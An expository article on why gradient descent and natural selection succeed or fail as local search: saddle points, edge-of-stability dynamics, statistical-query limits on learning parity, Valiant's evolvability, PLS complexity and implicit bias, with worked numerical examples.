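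Their complaint was about slow progress as well as local optima, and faster computers dealt with part of it. Minsky later told an interviewer that "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, and that a million was no longer so bad. Hinton wrote in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that gradient descent worked well on small tasks, and that the next challenge was to make it converge faster and generalise better.

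The premise about local optima had mathematical support. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1995) that the loss of even one artificial neuron with an S-shaped response can have a number of local minima that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This can happen when each weight affects only its own group of training examples and each group alone produces two minima, because every combination of those minima is then a minimum of the total loss. Twenty weights give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million.

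In a 2007 chapter quoted on a Simon Fraser University course page, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio called local minima or plateaus a common explanation for the difficulty of training deep networks. They thought the problem was particularly bad in narrow networks. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that fear of poor local minima had helped drive most researchers away from neural networks in the late 1990s. They now considered such minima "rarely a problem with large networks", because training nearly always reached solutions of similar quality from any starting point.

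In *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, Wu, Zhu and E (2017) tested different starting points. They trained one network on handwritten digits and a larger one on small photographs, drawing the initial weights from four different random distributions and repeating each combination six times. Average training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every case. Networks trained on the exact gradient of 10,000 digits, without the noise in SGD, still classified about 97 to 98% of new digits correctly, so the search did not depend on that noise. Wu and colleagues conclude that good solutions have far larger basins of attraction, the regions from which a search flows to them. However, they infer the size of the basins mainly from the success of the runs, so their conclusion partly restates what it is meant to explain. Forty-eight runs without a failure are also compatible with a failure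 rate of up to about 6%.

Many early training failures probably had causes other than local minima. The S-shaped units of the 1980s have a slope of at most 1/4, and backpropagation multiplies the slopes across layers. With ten layers and weights near 1, the product is less than one millionth, so the early layers barely change even when the search is far from a minimum. Rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, have a slope of 1 whenever they are active. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, also credit better starting weights and a careful choice of optimiser.

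### Minima and saddle points

A setting with zero gradient may be a saddle point rather than a local minimum. At a saddle point, the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, like a mountain pass. The earlier network with two weights in series, whose loss is (2uv − 6)², has a saddle point at u = v = 0, where both slopes are zero and the loss is 36. Raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 35.76, while raising one to 0.1 and lowering the other to −0.1 increases it to 36.24.

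Gradient descent that starts exactly at this saddle never moves. If it starts at u = v = 0.01 with a step size of 0.01, each step at first multiplies both weights by about 1.24, and they reach 1 after a little over 20 steps. Starting a hundred times closer to the saddle only doubles the number of steps. With small steps, the search ends at the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line u = −v, and a random start has no chance of landing there. Escape takes much longer from flatter saddles, such as the one at zero for three weights in series, where the loss has no curvature.

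A calculation suggests why saddles should outnumber minima. Suppose that at a point of zero gradient, the loss is equally likely to curve up or down in each of d directions, independently of the others. The point is a minimum only if the loss curves up in all d directions, which has probability 2⁻ᵈ, or about one in a thousand for ten directions and one in a million for twenty.

This calculation still allows for many minima. If the loss has two minima and two maxima in each of 20 independent directions, it has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, points of zero gradient. Only about one in a million of these is a minimum, but that is still about a million minima, as in the single-neuron example. Whether training gets stuck depends on how high these minima are and how often the search reaches them.

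The curvatures are not independent either. They come from a single matrix, the Hessian, which records how the slope for each weight changes as any weight changes. Interactions between weights push the curvatures apart, which makes them less likely to all be positive. In a standard model of random 2 × 2 symmetric matrices, both curvatures are positive about 15% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

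The curvatures also depend on the loss. Wu and colleagues split the Hessian of a squared-error loss into two parts. The first comes from the slopes of the network's outputs and can never curve downwards. The second multiplies each example's error by the curvature of the network's output, so it can curve either way but shrinks as the errors shrink. At u = v = 0 in the two-weight network, the first part is zero, the error is −6, and the second part gives curvatures of 24 and −24. Where the error is zero, the second part vanishes and no direction curves downwards. Directions that curve downwards are therefore more likely where the loss is high.

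Physicists had found that in certain random landscapes with many dimensions, points of zero gradient far above the global minimum are overwhelmingly likely to be saddles. In a 2014 paper on saddle points, Yann Dauphin and colleagues looked for points of zero gradient in small networks trained on shrunken images of digits and objects. They found that the points with higher loss had a larger share of downward directions. On this view, when a search gets stuck at a true minimum, the loss there is usually low.

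*Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) treats the extension to large networks as an appealing conjecture. It traces the intuition to Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik's 1989 proof that a network with one hidden layer of purely linear units has saddle points but no local minima other than the global minimum. Neither this proof nor the result for random landscapes proves the conjecture, because linear networks can only represent straight-line relationships and the landscapes of real networks are not random.

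### Spare parameters and connected solutions

In a sufficiently wide network, adjusting the last layer's weights alone can remove every training error. Suppose the last layer computes a weighted sum of m hidden units. Let H be the table of their activities, with one row for each of the n training examples, and let r be the list of errors. The slopes of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights are then proportional to Hᵀr.

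- At any local minimum these slopes are all zero, so Hᵀr = 0.
- If no row of H is a combination of the others, the only solution is r = 0.
- The network then fits every example exactly, so the minimum is a global one.

The rows can be independent in this way only if there are at least as many hidden units as examples. Even then, some weight settings make them dependent, for instance by switching many units off. The argument also doesn't cover the pretraining of language models, which typically have far fewer parameters than training tokens.

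Spare parameters also connect solutions to one another. The two-weight network fits its example wherever uv = 3, which gives one curve of solutions with both weights positive and another with both negative. Any path between the two has to pass through a point where u or v is zero and the loss is 36. With a second hidden unit, the condition becomes u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = 3, and a path exists with zero loss all the way:

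| Setting | u₁ | v₁ | u₂ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Transfer the work to unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reverse the idle weight | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Transfer the work back | −1 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

Real networks have similar paths. In 2018, two teams, led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler, each trained image classifiers from different random starts and searched for paths between the resulting weights. The straight line between two networks crossed a region of high loss, but the teams found curved or bent paths along which the loss stayed low. Pascanu and colleagues report that minima often lie in basins where the loss stays low even along the straight line between them. These basins are most common among networks that share part of their training, such as models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network.

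These paths show that valleys that look separate in a two-dimensional drawing can be parts of the same valley. But this isn't evidence that gradient descent travels along them, because the researchers found the paths only after training, using a second search that was given both endpoints.

### Wright's valleys, Fisher's dimensions and Gavrilets's ridges

Biologists had a version of this argument much earlier. In a 1932 paper, Sewall Wright pictured the fitness of different gene combinations as a landscape with many peaks. Selection takes a population up the nearest peak and holds it there, because reaching a higher peak means crossing a valley of less fit combinations. Wright proposed that a species could escape if it was divided into small, partly isolated groups. Genetic drift could carry one group across a valley, and its descendants could then spread the better combination.

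Fisher doubted that the population would be trapped. In a 1931 letter to Wright, he guessed that with n genetic factors, only a fraction of about 2⁻ⁿ of the stationary points would be stable against every kind of change, and that each new mutation would have an even chance of opening a way out. This is the same calculation used for networks, with the same assumption of independence.

In the 1990s, Sergey Gavrilets argued that high-dimensional landscapes contain connected ridges of well-adapted genotypes. Suppose a genome has 1,000 positions with two variants each, so each genotype has 1,000 neighbours one mutation away. If genotypes are viable at random, a connected network of viable ones spans the whole space once slightly more than one in 1,000 is viable. On a square grid, where each cell has four neighbours, the share needed is about 59%. A population in the larger space can therefore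 travel far by single mutations without crossing a valley of low fitness.

Gavrilets's ridges resemble the low-loss paths between networks. A connected ridge lets a population drift between distant genotypes of similar fitness, but it need not lead to a higher peak, just as a low-loss path need not lead to a lower minimum. Real genotypes are also not viable at random, because neighbouring genotypes tend to have similar fitness. Both biology and machine learning give reason to distrust two-dimensional drawings of landscapes, but how rugged a particular landscape is has to be measured.

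### Training at the edge of stability

Pascanu and colleagues describe evidence that training has a short initial stage, in which the weights jump from one basin to another, and a much longer one within a single basin. Some earlier measurements seemed to fit the common textbook comparison of gradient descent to a ball rolling smoothly down into a valley. They recount that when researchers drew a straight line from a network's initial weights to its final ones, the loss fell steadily along it, though later work questioned this result.

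Even within a basin, the search often does not move smoothly downhill. For a step size η, the general limit on curvature is 2/η. The loss in the one-parameter example has a curvature of 8, so gradient descent diverged at step sizes above 0.25.

In the two-weight network, the curvature across the valley of solutions is 8(u² + v²). At u = 1 and v = 3 it is 80, but with a step size of 0.03 the limit is about 67. Gradient descent cannot settle there, even though the loss is zero. If it starts nearby, at u = 1 and v = 3.1, it behaves as follows:

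| Step | u | v | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 3.05 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 3.13 | 4.83 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 2.32 | 18.8 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 2.36 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 1.28 | 2.25 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 1.33 | 2.28 | 0.004 |

The search bounces between the sides of the valley in growing swings, and the loss rises to more than 400 times its starting value. The bouncing also moves the weights along the valley to a place where the curvature is only about 55. There the swings shrink and the search converges.

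Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that real networks routinely train near this limit. When they used the exact gradient, the largest curvature of the loss, called the sharpness, tended to rise until it reached 2/η and then hovered there. They named this the edge of stability. The loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. On a convex bowl with curvature above 2/η, the search would have diverged.

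A group including Cohen and Alex Damian explained the long-term motion in work on "central flows", published in 2024 and 2025. They replaced the oscillating path with a smooth path through its middle. Suppose the weights swing by equal amounts x to either side of a central point, along the direction of greatest curvature. The first-order effects of the two swings cancel, but the average gradient still differs from the gradient at the centre by ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. The centre therefore moves as

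dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The first term lowers the loss and the second lowers the sharpness. When the sharpness exceeds the limit, the swings grow and the second term becomes stronger, which brings the sharpness back down and lets the swings shrink. The researchers calculate σ² from the requirement that the sharpness stay at 2/η.

The resulting equation accurately predicted the averaged paths of several kinds of network, including transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The group also derived flows for RMSProp, a predecessor of Adam. But the derivation is informal and applies to training on the exact gradient. With small mini-batches, the sharpness commonly levels off below 2/η, so the equation does not describe an ordinary SGD run.

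The edge of stability weakens the old objection, which depends on the assumption that a search settles in whatever minimum it first approaches. The search cannot settle in a minimum that is too sharp for its step size, so the step size helps determine which solution it reaches, as well as how quickly it gets there.

### Where training still gets stuck

Small networks can get stuck. A single rectified linear unit with a negative weight outputs zero for every positive input, so if the training inputs are all positive, its slope is zero and it never learns. If the weight's sign is random, this happens in half of all starts. Developers draw the starting weights independently, so in a layer of ten such units, all ten output zero in only about one start in a thousand, and one active unit is enough to give the search a nonzero slope.

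The data can also create bad local minima. *Local minima in training of neural networks* constructs very small data sets on which a network's loss has them, so no general theorem can rule them out for every network and data set. Even the exclusive-or network has an error surface complicated enough that Bland (1998) wrote a technical report on it, *Learning XOR*, which covers its local minima and saddle points. Much larger networks also cannot learn some functions, for reasons that have little to do with local minima.

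Nobody has yet proved why training succeeds so reliably in large language models, which are not linear and cannot fit every token exactly. Different runs reach similar losses, but this does not show that they avoid getting stuck, because the lowest loss such a network could reach is unknown and the runs could all be stopping equally far above it. LeCun and colleagues allowed for a similar possibility in 2015, writing that it hardly matters which of the many saddle points a search gets stuck at, since almost all of them have similar losses.

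## What local search provably cannot learn

Gradient descent cannot efficiently learn some functions that a small network can represent exactly. The standard example is parity, where the label depends on whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. The proof relies on the gradient being an average over the data, not on local minima.

### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns introduced statistical queries in the 1990s to design learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) gives the formal definition. The learner chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input x and its label y, with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within a tolerance τ of the average of φ over all the data, without seeing any individual examples. The error may be the least helpful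 one that the tolerance allows.

The slope of the loss with respect to a weight w fits this description because the loss is an average over examples, E[ℓ(w; x, y)], so its slope is the average of the individual slopes, E[∂ℓ/∂w]. If a network has a million weights and the computer calculates each slope with some error, one step of gradient descent amounts to a million statistical queries.

Averaging the slopes from individual examples discards information. In the earlier toy example with the points (2, 6) and (2, 10), the individual slopes are 8w − 24 and 8w − 40, and their average is 8w − 32. Two copies of the point (2, 8) would give the same average at every w. Gradient descent using the average slope therefore makes the same updates from the same starting w for both data sets, even though their examples differ.

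### Why parity defeats a gradient

Suppose every combination of n input bits is equally likely, and the label y is −1 if the hidden subset contains an odd number of ones and +1 otherwise. With the subset {1, 2}, the label depends on whether the first two bits differ, and with {2, 3}, on whether the second and third differ. These two labels agree exactly when the first and third bits are equal, which is half the time.

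The same holds for any two different subsets. Multiplying their labels cancels the bits they share and leaves the parity of the bits in only one subset. That parity is odd for half of all inputs, so the average product is zero and the two functions are uncorrelated.

For a network with output p and loss ½(p − y)², the slope for one weight is

E[p·g] − E[y·g]

where g is the slope of the network's output with respect to that weight. The first term is the same whichever subset is hidden. All the information about the subset is in the second term, the correlation between the label and g.

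The n bits have 2ⁿ possible subsets. Because the subsets' parities are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, they behave like perpendicular axes of unit length. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations of g with all of them add up to E[g²], so the average squared correlation is E[g²]/2ⁿ. With 30 bits, the part of the slope that depends on the subset is typically about 1/33,000 of the size of g. Detecting a signal that small would take around a billion examples with 30 bits, and around 10³⁰ with 100 bits.

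For some weights, g might happen to correlate strongly with the right parity, but the fixed total means it cannot correlate strongly with the parities of many subsets at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a query with tolerance τ can effectively test only about 1/τ² subsets. At a tolerance of 0.01, that is 10,000 subsets per query, so covering all the subsets of 100 bits would take about 10²⁶ queries.

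Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a bound of this kind for any network architecture. They tested it on a network whose single hidden layer had ten units per input bit, more than enough to represent every parity. Accuracy fell as the number of bits grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training. They note that the difficulty comes from not knowing which subset of the bits determines the parity. If the designer knows in advance that the target is the parity of all the bits, for instance, a suitable network can learn it.

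An algorithm that uses the examples individually has no such trouble. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0:

- The input 110 with an odd label gives s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- The input 011 with an odd label gives s₂ + s₃ = 1.
- The input 111 with an even label gives s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and the hidden subset is {1, 3}. The general method is Gaussian elimination. For 30 bits, 40 random examples determine the subset more than 99.9% of the time. But the method depends on correct labels. If some labels are wrong, the best-known alternative, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time.

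Gradient descent can also learn parities that involve only a few bits. If the learner knows that the subset contains k of d bits, the number of candidates grows roughly as dᵏ instead of 2ᵈ. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a two-layer network can learn such a parity from about dᵏ⁻¹ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the statistical-query limit. They used sign SGD, which keeps only the sign of each slope. For 100 bits, dᵏ⁻¹ is 10,000 when three bits matter and 10¹⁸ when ten do.

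*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) examines this difficulty in the loss landscape of tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that combines its inputs in pairs or small groups along the branches of a tree. These networks can represent parity, and the paper proves that every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global one. But it also identifies a very flat saddle point around a half-learned parity of n bits. Moving a small distance r from that point lowers the loss by at most about rⁿᐟ², which for 40 bits and a distance of 0.1 is about 10⁻²⁰. The absence of bad minima therefore does not guarantee that training will succeed in a reasonable time.

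### Valiant's evolvability

Natural selection has the same weakness in a model from Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009). Valiant asked which mechanisms a population of realistic size could evolve in a realistic number of generations. In the model, an organism has a circuit r that responds to each condition x with +1 or −1, and an ideal function f gives the best response. The circuit's performance is E[f(x)r(x)], which is 1 if it always responds correctly and −1 if it never does.

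In each generation, mutation produces variants of the current circuit, and each variant is tested under a sample of conditions. If some variants beat the current circuit by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that performs about as well replaces it. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process reaches nearly perfect performance with high probability, for every ideal function in the class and from every starting circuit. The numbers of variants, conditions and generations must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs and in the inverse of the permitted error.

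Functions that are true exactly when every input in some unknown set is on are evolvable, provided that all combinations of inputs are equally likely. Each mutation adds, removes or swaps one input. Suppose the ideal function requires inputs 1, 2 and 3. An initial circuit that always responds "true" is wrong in seven of every eight cases. Requiring input 4 lowers the error to one half, even though input 4 is irrelevant, because the circuit now responds "true" less often. Later mutations can remove input 4.

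Parity is not evolvable in Valiant's model, no matter which of the allowed gene encodings and mutation procedures is used. Valiant acknowledges that parities may seem biologically unnatural, and treats this as a prediction of the theory, since evolution could not have relied on acquiring such functions.

*Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) reports that Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable in Valiant's model exactly when an algorithm can learn it from correlational queries. Such a query returns an approximate value of E[g(x)f(x)], where f is the target function and the learner chooses g. One direction of the theorem is unsurprising, because comparing the performance of two circuits amounts to comparing two correlations.

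The other direction requires turning queries into mutations. Feldman gives an especially clear version for organisms whose responses can take any value between −1 and 1 and whose performance depends on squared error. Let ψ be the current response, and suppose that some g with E[g²] ≤ 1 has a correlation of at least γ with the remaining error f − ψ. A mutation that changes the response to ψ + γg changes the average squared error by

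−2γE[g(f − ψ)] + γ²E[g²] ≤ −2γ² + γ² = −γ²

The squared error starts at 4 or less, so at most 4/γ² such mutations are needed. Performance never has to fall. If a mutation pushes the response outside the permitted range, cutting it back to that range can only reduce the error.

Correlational queries look weaker than statistical queries, but for labels of ±1 any query φ(x, y) splits into two parts:

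φ(x, y) = ½[φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1)] + ½y[φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1)]

The first part does not depend on the label, so a learner that knows how often each input occurs can calculate its average without a query. The second part is a correlational query. In the parity problem all inputs are equally likely, so evolution in Valiant's model and noisy gradient descent have the same limit. When the distribution of inputs is unknown, evolution with this measure of performance can be weaker than noisy gradient descent.

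The negative results are more convincing than the positive ones as claims about biology. Valiant's model allows almost any genetic encoding and set of mutations, including ones that no organism has, so a function that cannot evolve in the model is unlikely to evolve in nature by the same process. Real organisms may still be unable to evolve a function that can evolve in the model. The model also keeps the ideal function fixed, but *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (Kanade, Valiant and Vaughan, 2010) proves that any class evolvable under a given distribution of conditions can also evolve when the ideal function drifts slowly enough.

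### How SGD can escape the limit

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that SGD can train a polynomial-size network to learn anything that some other algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, including parity. This appears to contradict the parity limit, but the paper also proves that gradient descent on the full data, with modest noise in its gradients, cannot learn parity, whatever its starting weights.

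The two results are compatible because SGD in Abbe and Sandon's construction uses one example per step. The slope for a single example is not an average, so it can reveal that example's input and label. Abbe and Sandon choose starting weights that make the network work like a computer. Some weights serve as memory, and each SGD step writes information about the current example into them. The rest of the network runs a learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, on the stored information. The designer must build the algorithm for finding the hidden subset into the starting weights, but does not need to know the subset itself.

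Larger batches require more precise gradient calculations to preserve the effect of individual examples. Changing one example in a batch of b shifts the average gradient by an amount proportional to 1/b, which rounding can erase. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that SGD can still imitate any algorithm that learns from examples if the rounding unit ρ is smaller than 1/(8b), or 1/8,000 for a batch of 1,000. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm. The same construction works with the full data set if the precision is high enough, so it does not depend on the randomness of SGD.

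This theorem refutes the general claim that SGD cannot learn parity. But it gives little reason to expect ordinary training to succeed, because ordinary training starts from random weights that contain no elimination algorithm. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) call the network in the construction "highly synthetic". They also criticise the usual way of applying statistical-query results to SGD, because it assumes worst-case errors, whereas SGD's errors come from the random choice of examples.

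They therefore proved limits for unmodified SGD directly. Their targets depend on only a few directions in d-dimensional space, and the network must align its first layer with those directions. When the loss is nearly flat, random variation between examples dominates the updates, and the weights move almost like a random walk. A random direction in 10,000 dimensions typically has an alignment of only about 0.01 with any given direction, so the search gets almost no useful signal. They showed that a two-layer network trained this way cannot learn certain periodic targets, which extend parity to continuous inputs, in a polynomial number of steps.

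### Stepping stones

Parity is hard for local search because finding part of the hidden subset does not lower the loss. If the subset has ten bits, the parity of any nine of them is uncorrelated with the label. Training is much easier when learning simpler parts of the answer lowers the loss.

With bits written as ±1, a parity is the product of the bits in its subset. A staircase function adds such products in order of length:

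f(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

The term x₁ correlates with f by itself, so gradient descent can find it. Once the network has a unit that represents x₁, multiplying it by each of the other bits reveals x₁x₂, and the longer products can be found the same way. With 30 bits and ten terms, this takes fewer than 300 comparisons. Finding the ten-bit product without the shorter ones means searching about 30 million subsets. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) proved that a layer-by-layer form of stochastic descent learns such functions in polynomial time on networks with a regular structure. In their experiments, standard image-recognition architectures also learned them with stochastic gradient descent.

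A step can add more than one bit. A function's leap complexity is the size of the largest jump the learner cannot avoid, and *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) compares it with several kinds of staircase. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of three, because the learner must discover three new bits together. In the cases that theorists have analysed, the data required typically grows roughly as dᵏ⁻¹ for a leap of k, as it does for a parity of k bits. The data required therefore depends more on the largest leap than on the complexity of the final function.

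Teachers can also supply the intermediate steps. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several small images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. The label indicated whether the number of lines with a given slope was odd or even. When the network received only this label, training became much slower as the number of images grew, until the network made no progress in 20,000 steps. When it also received the slope of each line, it performed well after 2,500 steps. The extra labels did not change the final task or the network's ability to represent it.

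*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) applies the idea to post-training, using a chain of parities in which the model has to produce a long sequence of correct intermediate answers. Ordinary fine-tuning followed by standard reinforcement learning failed on this task. Training succeeded with *adaptive revealing*, which gives the model part of a correct solution to complete and adjusts the length of that part based on the model's earlier success.

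Valiant proposed that biological evolution also proceeds in stages, each of which brings a new target within reach. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested a similar idea in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* with Avida, a system in which computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Programs received more time for performing logic functions on pairs of 32-bit numbers. The hardest function, EQU, outputs 1 at each position where the two numbers have the same bit. It is the negation of two-bit parity, and the programs had to build it from a single basic logic operation.

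| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was essential, since EQU could still evolve when the researchers removed some of the other rewards. The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they depended on many earlier ones, including some that had been harmful when they arose. The experiment is strong evidence that intermediate rewards make a difference, but it does not show how often they occur in nature, because the researchers chose the rewards. Zero successes in 50 populations is also compatible with a success rate of a few per cent.

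### How long the climb can take

Even when every step improves the score, a search can take too long to reach a local optimum. To study this, Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined a class of problems called PLS, for polynomial local search, in *How Easy Is Local Search?* (1988). The task in these problems is only to find a local optimum, and a computer can quickly score any solution and either find a better neighbour or confirm that none exists.

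One such problem is to divide n people into two teams, moving one person at a time, so that the total rivalry between the teams is as large as possible. For some rivalry scores and starting teams, every sequence of improving moves that reaches a local optimum is exponentially long. The problem is also PLS-complete, so any fast method for finding its local optima, whether or not it uses local search, would give a fast method for every problem in PLS.

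These long climbs require scores with many digits. Suppose there are 100 people, which makes 4,950 pairs, and every rivalry is a whole number from 0 to 10. The total is then at most 49,500. Every improving move raises it by at least 1, so the search must stop within 49,500 moves.

The limit on how many steps gradient descent needs also depends on the precision required. If the curvature of a loss never exceeds 1, a gradient descent step with learning rate 1 lowers the loss by at least half the squared length of the gradient. If the starting loss is 1 above the lowest possible value, the search therefore finds a gradient shorter than ε within 2/ε² steps. For ε = 0.001, that is two million steps, and each additional decimal digit of precision multiplies the limit by 100.

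Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2021) that this dependence on precision is hard to avoid. They studied the problem of finding a point where gradient descent would approximately stop. Even for smooth functions of two variables on a square, this is as hard as any problem in both PLS and PPAD, a class that includes computing equilibria in games, when the required precision is part of the input. Developers rarely need such precision because they stop training when the model is good enough.

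Kaznatcheev applied these ideas to biology in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). He showed that a population moving by one beneficial mutation at a time can take exponentially long to reach the peak of some fitness landscapes, even when there is only one peak and no valleys to cross. If PLS contains problems that no fast algorithm can solve, then on some more rugged landscapes no evolutionary process can find even a local peak quickly. Populations on such landscapes can keep improving for a very long time, which Kaznatcheev regards as a possible explanation for open-ended evolution. A limit on reaching a peak therefore need not stop a population from becoming more complex or capable.

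Some of these limits rest on unproved assumptions, while others need none:

| Limit | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Parity requires exponentially many statistical queries | None |
| Parity is not evolvable in Valiant's model | None |
| Some single-peaked landscapes take exponentially long to climb by single beneficial mutations | None |
| No method can quickly find local optima for every problem in PLS | PLS contains problems without polynomial-time algorithms |
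| No method can quickly find high-precision stopping points for gradient descent | Some problems in both PLS and PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm |
| No efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert |

### What the limits exclude in practice

The theorems show that local search cannot quickly learn certain families of functions, mainly those where knowing part of the answer barely improves the score. Furman and colleagues consider such worst cases clearly unrealistic, given how well deep learning works. Useful tasks often provide intermediate steps. For example, a language model can lower its loss by learning common words, then grammar, then the subject of a text. Theorists do not yet have a general test for whether a practical task has enough of this structure, so they can seldom use the theorems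 to predict failure on a particular task.

A trained system can also solve problems that its training method could not learn to solve directly from examples. Gradient descent may be unable to find a hidden parity from labelled examples, but it can train a model on textbooks and code that explain Gaussian elimination. The model can then solve a new parity problem by following the procedure or writing a program for it, with no change to its weights. People can do the same, although their brains evolved by natural selection, which cannot evolve parity functions directly in Valiant's model. Some tasks remain out of reach, such as recovering a well-chosen encryption key when a nearly correct guess looks no better than a random one, but these are also hard for human experts.

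## Why the training data and the objective do not fix the solution

When local search fits the training data, it has usually found one of many solutions that fit equally well, and the learning method's inductive bias determines which one.

### One example and two weights

Suppose a model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has a single training example, the input (1, 2) with the target 5. The loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The search starts at (0, 0).

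The slope for w₂ is always twice the slope for w₁, so gradient descent changes w₂ twice as fast. With a step size of 0.05, it moves to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and converges to (1, 2). Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope, so it changes both weights by the same amount. If its steps shrink, it ends at (5/3, 5/3). Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steeper slope, which is w₂, and ends at (0, 2.5).

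| Method | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 2) | Prediction for (1, 0) | Measure of size it keeps smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | Sum of squares |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 1.67 | Largest weight |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 5 | 0 | Sum of absolute values |

All three methods reach a loss of zero. Each finds the smallest weights that fit the example, but by a different measure of size.

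For gradient descent, the reason is that every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the search never moves in the perpendicular direction (2, −1), where movement would not change the training prediction. Adding c times (2, −1) to the solution (1, 2) would raise its sum of squares by 5c², so (1, 2) is the solution with the smallest sum of squares. The solution found also depends on the starting point. From (3, 0), gradient descent ends at (3.4, 0.8) and predicts 3.4 for the input (1, 0).

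Adam ends where sign descent does, because its separate step size for each weight cancels the factor of two between the slopes.

Researchers call such a preference an implicit bias when it comes from the training algorithm rather than from an explicit term in the loss. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that many researchers believe implicit bias is a key reason neural networks generalise.

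### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much freedom real networks have. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, first with the correct labels and then with random ones. The network, the optimiser and the learning rates stayed the same. One network with 1.6 million parameters gave these results:

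| Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing among ten categories would give 10%, so the second network had memorised its training images and learned nothing that applied to other images. Training on random labels took longer by only a small factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

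A simple network can memorise on this scale. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can give any n examples any labels, where d is the number of values in each input. The network uses d parameters to project the examples onto a line, and it has one hidden unit per example, which switches on just before that example's position. The output weights can then be set in order along the line, so that fitting each example leaves the outputs for earlier ones unchanged.

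The experiment shows that the optimisation principle cannot explain generalisation by itself. Both networks were trained by the same local search and fitted their training data perfectly, but only one could classify new images. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so any explanation of why one network generalised and the other did not has to include them.

It also rules out the idea that training can, in effect, reach only simple functions. Random labels follow no simple rule, so every function that fits them is complicated. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, a learner restricted to simple functions would have failed to fit the random labels. Training may still favour a simple function when one fits and find a complicated one otherwise.

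Developers often add explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, to discourage complicated solutions. The network in the table was trained without any. Adding a weight penalty and randomly cropping the training images raised its accuracy on new images to 89.05%, so most of its ability to generalise came from something other than these two measures.

### Models that tie in testing and diverge in use

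A test on new images exposes the memorising network, but it does not reveal other differences between solutions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Such models may still behave differently on data from other sources.

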